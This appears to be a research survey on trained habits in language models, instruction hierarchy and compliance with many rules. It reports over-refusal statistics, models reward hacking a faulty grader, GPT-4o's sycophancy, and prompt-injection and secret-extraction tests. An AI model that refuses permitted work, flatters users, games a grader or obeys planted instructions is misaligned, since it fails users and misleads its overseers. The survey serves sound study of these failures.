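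A habit that seems confined to one prompt can return under another. Training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompt during this training, and the models then rarely misbehaved when tested without a system prompt. The misbehaviour came back easily under the prompt "You are evil", and some of it came back under prompts about writing code, including "You write secure code".

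### Requests that resemble training examples

Incidental features of a user's request can also trigger a trained habit. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?" It answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They also asked it about 2+5=7 in many wordings, 20 times each. It answered "no" every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The researchers found no clear pattern in the wordings that failed.

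One explanation for these habits is the way developers assemble post-training data. Each dataset, or chunk, is supposed to teach a particular behaviour, such as correcting false claims. If most of the false claims in a chunk happen to share a phrasing, the model may learn to object to that phrasing.

Murray and colleagues built a search program called SURF to find such failures. It needs no access to the weights or the training data. A researcher describes a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right, and SURF repeats these steps:

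1. It picks up to five attributes from a long list, such as "The query is in Russian".
2. A language model writes a request that has all of them.
3. The model under test answers the request.
4. Another model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault.
5. SURF keeps the highest-scoring requests and favours their attributes in the next round.

An attribute's weight is the sum of the scores of the kept requests that contain it. If "short factual question" appears in two kept requests that scored 91 and 73, its weight is 164. An attribute found only in a request that scored 41 has a weight of 41, so SURF picks it a quarter as often. A typical round has 360 requests, and about 15 searches run in parallel.

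Murray and colleagues collected 75 final outputs for each combination of model and fault. In the search for unwarranted contradiction, 52% of the outputs from Haiku 4.5 showed the fault, compared with 39% for Sonnet 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1, 12% for Gemini 3 and 9% for Opus 4.5. In the search for unwarranted refusals, the figure was 100% for Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5.1 but 1% for Opus. SURF deliberately keeps the worst cases it finds, so these are not failure rates in ordinary use. The faults were fairly stable, however. When the researchers reworded the top 45 requests from each search 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, the average failure rate was generally still in the tens of percent. The study does not cover the newer models that have since replaced the ones tested.

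Tracing a failure to its source requires the training data, so the researchers used Tülu 3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, has released that data. Their second tool, TURF, takes a faulty answer, finds the 1,000 training answers whose descriptions match it most closely, and counts which features recur in the requests paired with those answers. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code that nobody had requested when a question used formal vocabulary. For this failure, 831 of the 1,000 matches were paired with requests that also used formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

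A match of this kind is only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues tested for a cause by retraining models on altered data. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct false claims about inventions, such as the premise of "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model had learned to deny true claims in the same format too, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers removed those examples or added true claims with proper answers, the retrained models denied fewer true claims and still rejected over 90% of the false ones.

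Repairs to training don't always work well. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B from learning four unwanted habits from the open dataset Dolci, including sycophancy on physics questions. The repairs only partly worked, and only the one for invented links to sensitive resources had a statistically reliable effect.

The searches on Claude had used the models without a system prompt. When Murray and colleagues repeated them with the prompts that Anthropic publishes, the failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce, but did not disappear. Anthropic's detailed descriptions of good behaviour may have helped, as may the extra text in the context, but the experiment did not separate the two explanations. In a separate test, the researchers put sample exchanges before the invention questions they asked Tülu 3, and the model made fewer false denials even when the samples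 were random or were themselves denials. It had learned the habit from short questions with nothing before them, and longer contexts did not resemble those examples.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI tried both a new prompt and a different set of weights to correct this sycophancy.

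OpenAI blamed a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how changing the weights of reward signals can favour flattery over honesty. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer two points above the honest one. If training gives the main reward a weight of 0.8 and user feedback a weight of 0.2, the honest answer scores higher by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.2 points, even though the scores from each signal are the same as before.

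OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second post, it suggested that changes involving memory and fresher data may also have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and has not published an experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

OpenAI's tests before the launch had not caught the sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead.

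By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly, and on Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not publish figures on how much the edit helped, but it evidently did not consider the edit enough, since it still replaced the model.

The phrase "Try to match the user's vibe" in the old system prompt did not cause the problem, although leaked copies of the prompt initially suggested that it had. Willison (2025) compared the versions from before and after the edit, and the new one told the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had also written that the original system message had unintended effects. Willison later added that OpenAI had said the phrase was not to blame and had described the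 new prompt as a temporary workaround. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt long before the problem began.

OpenAI planned to change both training and system prompts to prevent further sycophancy. In its GPT-5 documentation, the company claimed significant advances in minimising it.

### Whether a better prompt would be enough

Arguably, better prompts would have been enough to fix these habits. Anthropic's prompts removed most of the failures that SURF could find, and OpenAI used a prompt first when it needed to restrain GPT-4o. A prompt is also much quicker to change than a model.

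A prompt can greatly reduce a trained habit without removing it. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them when it had no system prompt. A prompt instructing it to refuse cut the rate to 26.2%. The original model accepted none under the same prompt, so the instruction suppressed only part of the trained habit. That rate might be tolerable for a harmless habit, but not for accepting harmful requests.

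In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, telling a model not to exploit the reward had no visible effect on how often it cheated. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks if the model supplied its own test function and that function ran without an error. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the prompt used in training and in 53.6% under the prompt that told it not to, a difference well within the variation between runs.

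Changing the training worked much better. The researchers added a penalty to the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce:

loss = loss on the programming task + 0.05 × D

D measures how far the model's answers without a system prompt have moved from those of the original model. With the penalty, cheating fell to 0.2% or less under all four prompts tested. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, close to the 45.4% from ordinary training and above the original model's 38.0%. These results come from only one small model, so the penalty may not work as well on large ones.

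Someone also has to notice a habit before writing a rule against it. OpenAI measured the rise in mentions of goblins in November 2025 but did not find the cause until after it had begun training GPT-5.5. It also launched the GPT-4o update without testing for sycophancy. A developer would have been unlikely to tell Haiku 4.5 not to deny correct sums before seeing it do so.

A rule in a system prompt also affects only the products that use that prompt. Roth's agents ran GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, which is separate from Codex, so a rule in the Codex prompt could not have kept the goblins out of his messages.

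## When system and user instructions conflict

Under the instruction hierarchy, a support bot whose developer restricts it to English should reply in English even if a user asks for French. If the user only asks for a short answer, the two instructions don't conflict and the model should follow both.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) ranks conversation history below the system and user messages, and tool results last. It can be hard to tell what counts as an instruction. Suppose the system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an email in the user's inbox asks for a release date. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the question is only content to report, but if the user wants the emails answered, it becomes a request that the model should decline.

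### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. They found that fine-tuning models on synthetic conflicts between messages of different priority made the models better at handling such conflicts. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) explains that the same idea covers several kinds of attack. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email, and a model that obeys them puts the lowest-priority level above the others.

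Researchers have since tried marking each token's source in the network's input, and using reinforcement learning to reward models for following the right message. In 2026, OpenAI researchers published IH-Challenge, a dataset for training models to follow the hierarchy.

Training helps a good deal, but many failures remain. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, compare several methods on IHEval, a benchmark of conflicts between system messages, user messages, history and tool results. A training method called HieraCRO raised the overall score of Llama-3.1-8B from 11.4% to 46.5%, and that of Qwen2.5-32B from 42.8% to 65.2%. Training can also improve a model on one kind of conflict while making it worse on another. After learning from example answers in a project called RealGuardrails, Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.2% on safety conflicts and 24.9%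 on rule following. Further training to prefer better answers to worse ones lowered the safety score to 20.7% and raised the rule-following score to 53.3%.

How well a model follows the instruction hierarchy also depends on which conflicts it is trained on. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, divide a task into goals (what to do) and constraints (how to do it). They found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals. After training on such conflicts, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B followed the hierarchy significantly better on a wide range of real-world tasks not covered in training.

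Products often need more than a system level and a user level. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines five: platform rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's message, and data or tool results. A model then has 10 pairs of levels to keep in order. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) replaces fixed levels with a number attached to each instruction. An instruction marked 82 outranks one marked 61, wherever they appear in the context.

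### Control Illusion

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, designed conflicting instructions so that a program could score the responses. They took 100 ordinary tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, and six pairs of constraints that no answer can satisfy together. One pair is at least 10 sentences and fewer than 5, and another is only English and only French. The others concern capital letters, word count and the use of particular words. In the basic set-up, the system message contains one constraint, and the user's message contains the task and the opposite constraint. Each pair is tested again with the two constraints swapped, which makes 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 tests.

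The table's second column shows how often each model followed a constraint when there was no conflict. The next two columns show the share of answers that satisfied only the system constraint, first in the basic set-up and then with "You must always follow this constraint" added to the system message.

| Model | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict, with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
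| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

Longer and more natural prompts did not solve the problem. In the basic set-up, they raised Claude's rate to 41.0% but lowered GPT-4o's to 35.8%.

Some answers satisfy neither constraint, so Geng and colleagues also calculate a priority adherence ratio:

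ratio = system only / (system only + user only)

If a model follows only the system constraint in 40% of answers, only the user's in 40% and neither in 20%, the ratio is 50%. A model whose answers didn't depend on where a constraint came from would also score 50%, because each constraint appears equally often in each role. Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23.6%, so when they followed only one constraint, it was usually the user's. GPT-4o mini scored 47.5%, so it followed each about equally often.

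The models also followed some constraints more often than others. When the user's message contained both conflicting constraints, all six models tended to use lower case rather than capitals, write more sentences rather than fewer, and leave keywords out rather than include them.

Models rarely mentioned the contradiction. GPT-4o mentioned it in 12.0% of its answers, and almost none of those followed only the user's constraint, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's instruction hierarchy training. But about half of the answers that mentioned the contradiction satisfied neither constraint.

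A further test in the 2025 version of *Control Illusion* suggests that the models could prioritise instructions when told which one took priority. The user's message contained both constraints, labelled "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2", and stated that the first took priority. The six models followed the first constraint in 52% to 81% of answers. Moving the statement to the system message made it slightly less effective. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four of the six kinds of conflict and tested it on the other two, but the improvements were inconsistent.

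### Authority, expertise and consensus

In another experiment, Geng and colleagues put both constraints in the user's message and attributed them to sources of different status. They contrasted a CEO with an intern, a paper in *Nature* with a personal blog, and a majority view with a minority one. The table gives the priority adherence ratio for the system message in the earlier experiment and for the higher-status source in this one.

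| Model | System over user | Authority | Expertise | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Each model's status scores are all higher than its score for the system role. Geng and colleagues conclude that models learn social hierarchies from general text, and that these hierarchies influence the models more than the formal roles added in post-training.

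The results support a weaker conclusion. The experiment varied both the order of the constraints and which one had the higher-status source, so a model that ignored status would score about 50%. Qwen scored only slightly above that for authority and expertise. Claude scored well below it, so it sided with the intern and the blog more often than with the CEO and *Nature*. Only consensus had the expected effect on all three models. The gap between status and formal roles is large for Qwen and Claude mainly because they sided against the system message so often.

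The experiment also never tested a claim of authority in the user's message against a conflicting instruction in the system prompt, so it does not show that users can override a developer's instructions by citing an important source.

### Where reasoning models go wrong

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives researchers some evidence of how a failure happened. Kariyappa and Suh sort failures by the first step that went wrong. In an identification failure, the reasoning misses one of the instructions or the conflict between them. In a resolution failure, the reasoning identifies the conflict but prioritises the wrong instruction. In a realization failure, the reasoning reaches the right decision, but the answer doesn't follow it.

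They adapted 541 formatting conflicts and 1,860 safety conflicts from IHEval. The safety conflicts include attempts to extract a secret that the system prompt protects. They inserted zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting request. They then ran Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on these conversations, and a judge model read the reasoning behind each failed answer.

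The most common of the three failures varied. When Qwen3.6 failed on formatting conflicts with nothing inserted, it usually identified the conflict but resolved it wrongly. As the distance grew, it failed more often, and increasingly because it missed the system instruction. Gemma failed less often, but its failures shifted the same way.

On safety, Gemma rarely failed at any distance. Qwen3.6 failed more often, mainly because it made the wrong decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly made the right decision but then broke the rule in its answer. In one safety example, the model noted in its reasoning that a secret code must not appear, then included the code in its answer when describing the system prompt. In some of its failures, Claude refused the request but quoted the phrase it was supposed to protect.

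Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that written reasoning is an incomplete record of what the network computes. These categories therefore describe the visible reasoning and may miss the underlying cause.

Models can often detect a conflict that they fail to act on. In a separate test, the system prompt told Gemma to respond only in English, and the user asked it to rewrite its last answer in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. When asked directly whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was almost always right.

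Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two repairs that need no training, an input check and an output check. The input check uses a second run of the model to look for conflicts while the first run writes the answer. If the second run finds a conflict, the harness discards the answer and starts again with a warning in the context. The output check has the model review its draft and rewrite it if the draft breaks a higher-priority rule.

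The output check reduced failures in formatting conflicts by 81% to 99% on Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The input check helped somewhat less, but it increased Gemma's median response time by only 17%, compared with 48% for the output check.

Claude's behaviour was harder to correct. Its output checks falsely reported a conflict in 20.8% of harmless requests from the safety tests, while Gemma's and GPT-5.3's never did. The checks were also less effective against an automated attacker that revised its message after each failed attempt. The input check reduced the attacker's success rate against GPT-5.3 by 45% and the output check reduced it by 30%, but the reductions for Claude were smaller. A plain reminder to follow the hierarchy made Claude more vulnerable to this attacker.

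### How the conflict appears inside the network

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight open models on 41 conflicts, mostly about format, wording and style. Without a conflict, every model followed the constraints at least 94% of the time. When instructions conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system instruction ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the best model.

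The researchers isolated the effect of the system role by comparing these results with a control in which both constraints were in the user's message. Putting a constraint in the system message made Gemma-4-31B 45 percentage points more likely to follow it, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 20 points more likely. Qwen2.5-7B and two Llama models became less likely to follow it. The role made almost no difference to Gemma-3-27B, perhaps because its chat format has no separate system role and adds system text to the user's turn.

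Llama-3.1-8B might have followed user instructions over system instructions because nothing in the network represented the conflict. To test this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues examined its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. They fitted a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts from the total which instruction the model will follow.

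At the last token before the answer, the best probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two outcomes) of 97%. A predictor given only the conflicting constraints, the role of each and the wording of the messages reached 80%. So before the model starts its answer, its activations contain information about the outcome that those features don't provide. But this information may be specific to particular kinds of conflict. On Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes fitted to one category of conflict averaged only 50% and 56% on the others, where guessing would give 50%.

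A probe's weights also define a direction, v, in which researchers can push the activations, h, while the model writes:

new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. Balp-Straffon and colleagues averaged the directions from four probes, one for each of four conflicts, and tested the average on the same conflicts. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with system instructions rose from 13.2% to 53.0% of its coherent answers. Compliance exceeded 65% in six of the eight combinations of conflict and role but barely changed in the other two.

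Some of the gains came from poor answers that happened to pass the check. Under a somewhat weaker push, one answer that should have been in the present tense used the future tense and told the user that saving money was impossible. The scoring program accepted it because it contained few past-tense verbs.

The direction that best separated the outcomes of these four conflicts raised compliance to only 15.6%. A signal can therefore predict a model's choice well without being a good way to change it.

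Zeng and colleagues intervened on attention heads, the parts of the network that bring information from earlier tokens into the current computation. A head's output is a weighted sum:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here aₜ is how much attention the head gives to token t, and vₜ is the information it takes from that token. For each head, the method, V-Steer, estimates how much the system constraint and the user's constraint each contribute to the first word of the answer. Where the user's constraint contributes more, it multiplies vₜ by 3.5 for the tokens of the system constraint and by 0.25 for those of the user's.

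In the basic Control Illusion test, V-Steer raised compliance with system instructions from 6.8% to 83.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 10.1% to 74.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 14.2% to 83.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. Emphasising the system constraint in words helped little, perhaps because it left the pattern of attention heads that favoured the user almost unchanged. On IHEval, which has more varied conflicts, V-Steer raised the overall score of Llama-3.1-8B to 38.3%, less than HieraCRO training did.

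V-Steer requires identifying which words conflict. A simpler version treats the whole system message and the whole user message as conflicting, but it lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6%. A gentler setting lowered the MMLU score by only 1.9 points and still raised compliance to 60.6%.

Steering may not restore the authority of the system message. *Who is In Charge?*, an earlier study, found that steering strengthened whichever instruction the model seemed to favour, whether it came from the system or the user, and that even steering in random directions increased compliance. In the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, however, several other directions had little effect, so the improvement there probably depended on the direction used.

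### Whether these conflicts are a fair test

Few developers care whether a blog post has ten sentences, and one who asks for long answers may be happy for a user to request a short one. Siding with the user over style is therefore sometimes more helpful. Control Illusion partly answers this objection by testing emphasised prompts, which left little doubt that the developer's constraint was compulsory. The best result with these prompts was still only 63.8%.

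Formatting rules are useful for testing conflicts because a program can check whether a model followed them. Models can follow these rules when nothing conflicts, so a failure probably reflects how the model prioritises instructions more than its ability to follow them. Chen and colleagues also offer some evidence that artificial conflicts are relevant to ordinary use, since training on examples unlike typical requests improved behaviour on real-world tasks.

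Formatting scores are still a poor guide to security. Kariyappa and Suh also ran AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks while reading tool results that contain planted instructions. Without either check, the attacks succeeded in 3.69% of tests on Gemma-4-31B, 0.53% on GPT-5.3 and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet after eight exchanges, the same Gemma model had stopped following a simple language rule every time.

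The age of the models is a stronger objection. All six in Control Illusion date from 2024, and their results do not hold for every newer model. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the system role had almost no effect on the smallest Gemma 4 model they tested but a large effect on the biggest. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 also failed some of the 2026 tests. None of these experiments covers the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released.

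## How well instructions are followed as they multiply

Having to follow many instructions at once can make a model break one of them, even when nothing contradicts that instruction. In the 407 system prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected, an average of nearly 12 lines per prompt contain an emphatic word such as NEVER or CRITICAL.

To test how many instructions a model can follow at once, researchers mostly use rules that a program can check without anyone having to judge the answer, such as "write exactly three paragraphs" or "do not use the word 'cheap'".

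A language model can also judge whether answers follow instructions, but it may be far too lenient. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's judgements with a program's checks on answers meant to obey ten instructions. GPT-4o accepted 65.7% of the answers as obeying all ten, but the program found that only 21.3% did.

### Rules obeyed and responses without a mistake

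Two compliance rates are common. The per-rule rate is the share of rules that the model obeys, and the all-rules rate is the share of responses that obey every rule. Suppose a model writes two responses under ten rules each, obeying all ten in one and nine in the other. Its per-rule rate is 19/20, or 95%, but its all-rules rate is 50%.

If a model obeys each rule with probability p, and breaking one rule makes it no more or less likely to break another, the probability that it obeys all n rules is:

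p × p × … × p = pⁿ

| Per-rule rate | All of 5 rules | All of 10 rules | All of 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 0.003% |

A model that follows each rule 99% of the time will break at least one of 100 rules in most of its answers. To follow all 100 in 90% of answers, it would have to follow each one about 99.9% of the time.

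### How well the formula fits real models

Harada and colleagues took 216 writing tasks and added between one and ten compatible instructions to each, such as a word to include or a ban on commas. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, quotes their figures for GPT-4o. The model followed 94% of instructions when given one per task and 85% when given ten. Raising the first rate to the tenth power predicts that it would follow all ten instructions about 54% of the time, while the second rate predicts about 20%. The measured rate was 21%.

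The same pattern held across six models. When Harada and colleagues predicted how often a model would follow all ten instructions by multiplying the rates for each instruction tested alone, they were off by an average of 34 percentage points. When they multiplied the rates for the same instructions given alongside nine others, they were off by only 2 points. Multiplying therefore works well, but the rate for each instruction falls as the number of instructions grows.

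Compliance with a single rule can fall sharply as others are added. In a second test, models wrote short Python programs under up to six style rules, one of which limited line length. Gemini 1.5 Pro obeyed this rule 99% of the time when it was the only one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With five other rules, the figures fell to 20% and 2%. Testing each rule separately would not have revealed this drop. The extra rules had little effect on whether the programs worked.

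All of those models are now old. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with up to 12 rules of 36 kinds. The average per-rule rate with k rules was close to:

72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added rule therefore cut the rate to about 92% of its previous value. Given eight rules, the models obeyed 40.7% of them on average and all eight in 5.7% of answers.

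This seems to contradict the formula, since 0.407⁸ is only about 0.08%. Part of the gap probably comes from averaging very different models. Suppose one model follows each of eight rules 90% of the time and another follows each 10% of the time. Their average rate is 50%, for which the formula gives 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. But the first model follows all eight rules in 43% of its answers and the second almost never does, so the pair's average is about 22%. The formula applies only to one model's rates on one set of rules.

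Vasileva also measured whether rules tend to fail together, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means two rules always fail together. The average across pairs was 0.067. The strongest connections were between rules that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences tends to fail both a rule about the sentence count and a rule that the first letters of the sentences must spell a word.

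GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven rules it obeyed all of them in fewer than half its answers. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other 12 models at three or fewer.

Some of the low scores reflect Vasileva's limits on output length. Models that reason before answering can use up the limit before they finish. When Vasileva raised it from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, the model moved from tenth place to second. Refusals also affected the scores. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the possible tasks they failed.

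### Why each rule gets harder to follow

The per-rule rate may fall partly because the rules conflict with each other. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) built a benchmark with up to ten instructions and a tool that scores the conflict between them. They conclude that growing tension between instructions is an important cause of the decline.

Vasileva argues that pairs of rules don't interfere with each other, because their failures are nearly independent. But that finding doesn't rule out the tension Elder and colleagues describe, since a length limit could make every other rule harder to follow without making any two of them fail in the same answer. Vasileva also screened out impossible combinations, rejecting about 98% of the candidate sets of 12 rules, so the test contained less conflict than a random list would.

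Compatible rules can still be harder to follow together because they all constrain the same text. An answer with exactly four paragraphs, 50 words and no letter "g" is harder to write than one with any single feature. Kutomanov points out that compliance could fall in such a test because of the model's limits or because the task is harder, and that the data cannot separate the two.

Compliance depends a good deal on the kind of rule. Across all of Vasileva's tests with satisfiable rules, models avoided a forbidden word about 90% of the time but wrote the required number of paragraphs only about 40% of the time. As rules were added, compliance fell about twice as fast for rules about structure and order as for rules about particular words. Models often narrowly missed rules that they had to keep track of throughout an answer. An answer with 48 words instead of 50 fails, although a softer scoring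 method would give it 96%.

Telling models to plan before writing had no consistent effect on the three Vasileva tried. Asking them to check and revise their answers raised the share of answers that obeyed every rule by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but made no difference for Claude Opus 4.7. In a separate test on three models, Vasileva generated five answers to each request and counted a success if any of them obeyed every rule. This helped about two-fifths as much as it would have if the attempts had been independent, because models tended to repeat their mistakes.

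Elder and colleagues also tried improving answers after the model had written them. With their method, the share of instructions followed rose by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten. Harada and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than comparable models without reasoning, and that o3-mini did best at its highest reasoning setting.

### From 10 to 500 required words

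In a 2025 test called IFScale, Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words, with each word counting as one rule. According to Kutomanov's summary, even the best models included 68% of the words, or about 340, when given 500. A model that included each word at that rate would have essentially no chance of including all 500.

The decline followed three patterns. Models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to a certain number of required words, then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined at a steady rate, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined fastest at first. When many words were required, the most common mistake was leaving one out.

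Models were also more likely to miss words near the end of the list. This tendency was strongest with 150 to 200 words, while in the longest lists the mistakes were spread evenly. In Vasileva's tests, which used no more than 12 rules, a rule's position had almost no effect on whether models followed it.

IFScale has a weakness as a measure of capacity because the writing task also gets harder with each required word. A model could otherwise pass by listing the words, so the researchers rejected plain lists and incoherent reports and asked again. The model therefore had to fit hundreds of required words into one sensible report.

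### Replacing words in meaningless text

Kutomanov designed a test to avoid this problem. The model receives a string of unrelated nouns, ten to a line, and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", which means that every "lake" must be replaced with "stone". It must copy the text, applying all the rules and changing nothing else. Each rule applies to its own word, so adding a rule doesn't change what the others require. A program works out the correct answer and compares it with the model's, line by line.

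In one small example, a 20-word text consists of four nouns, each appearing five times. Two of the nouns have replacement rules, so the model must make ten replacements. The full experiment used texts of 20 to 10,240 words and lists of 1 to 256 rules. It covered 2,958 requests and 642,430 replacements, but only one model, GPT-4o mini from July 2024. Kutomanov warns that other models may behave differently.

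The analysis uses odds, the chance of a correct replacement divided by the chance of a wrong one. If p is the probability of a correct replacement, the statistical model has this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = baseline − cost of text length and position − cost of density − cost of list length − cost of the rule's place in the list + difficulty of the particular request

Density, the share of different words in the text that have a replacement rule, mattered much more than the number of rules. With eight rules, GPT-4o mini got about half the replacements right when the text had only eight different words, and nearly all of them right when it had 64, even though that text was longer. In the fitted model, replacing every word instead of very few divides the odds of success by more than 10,000.

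Each doubling of the rule list cuts the odds that a model follows a given rule by about 35%. Going from one rule to 128 takes seven doublings, which divides the odds by about 20. If the odds started at 10,000 to 1, they would still be about 500 to 1, or a 99.8% chance. Position in the list made almost no difference for the first eight rules, but the odds for rules 65 to 128 were about a third of those for the first rule.

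Long texts also caused errors. Length had little effect up to about 270 words, but beyond that each doubling of length divided the odds of avoiding an error at the start of the answer by about five. Deep into an answer, each doubling of the distance from the start divided the odds of avoiding an error by about 14.

Kutomanov distinguishes three kinds of failure:

1. The model makes a wrong replacement but keeps its place in the text.
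2. It drops or inserts a word, which spoils one line, and then recovers.
3. It loses its place completely by skipping, merging or adding lines, or it stops before the end.

The third kind occurred in 995 of the 2,958 requests. It was more common with longer texts and higher density, but the number of rules had no effect once the analysis accounted for length and density. Kutomanov suggests that a model keeps its place by matching the last few words it wrote with the original text, and that replacements break the match. The experiment did not test this explanation.

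The study's main result is an "instruction capacity" of about 37 to 38 rules at a 95% success rate, or 18 to 19 when every word needs replacing. The capacity might be useful for comparing models, but it isn't the number of rules at which individual replacements become only 95% reliable. Kutomanov calculates it by adding up the position penalties of all the rules in the list until they reach a fixed limit, whereas an actual replacement incurs the penalty for only one rule. Under the easy conditions behind the figure of 37 to 38, the fitted formulas imply that GPT-4o mini would almost never get a replacement wrong, even for the last of 37 rules.

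### Format, placement and length of the context

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested whether the format and placement of rules affect how well models follow them. The study gave Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models 10 to 160 rules, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The rules were written as Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), plain text, flowing prose or a table. Each model had 20 trials for each combination of number, format and placement.

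With 80 rules, no model produced an answer that obeyed all of them, whatever the format or placement. The models could still have followed most of the rules. A model that obeyed each rule 93% of the time would obey all 80 in only about 0.3% of answers, so it would more likely than not produce no perfect answer in the 160 trials at that level.

No model did reliably better with Markdown, and the larger Qwen model did better with plain text. At 160 rules, moving the rules between the system prompt and the user's message mattered at least as much as the format for four of the five models. But the system prompt was the better place for some models and the worse place for others, and for one model it made no difference. There is therefore no general reason to expect better compliance just because a long list of rules is in the system prompt. (Which instruction wins when the two places disagree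 is a separate matter.)

In a second experiment, Eliav tested how well the models could use facts from contexts of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. This measured recall, so it provides little direct evidence about how well models obey rules. Accuracy stayed high up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and then dropped sharply. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 percentage points between formats. The best format for one model or length could be the worst for another, and neither of the rankings Eliav had predicted was correct.

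The models never invented an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about facts missing from the text, and they rarely agreed with false claims. But they often refused to answer when the context was close to the maximum length they could handle.

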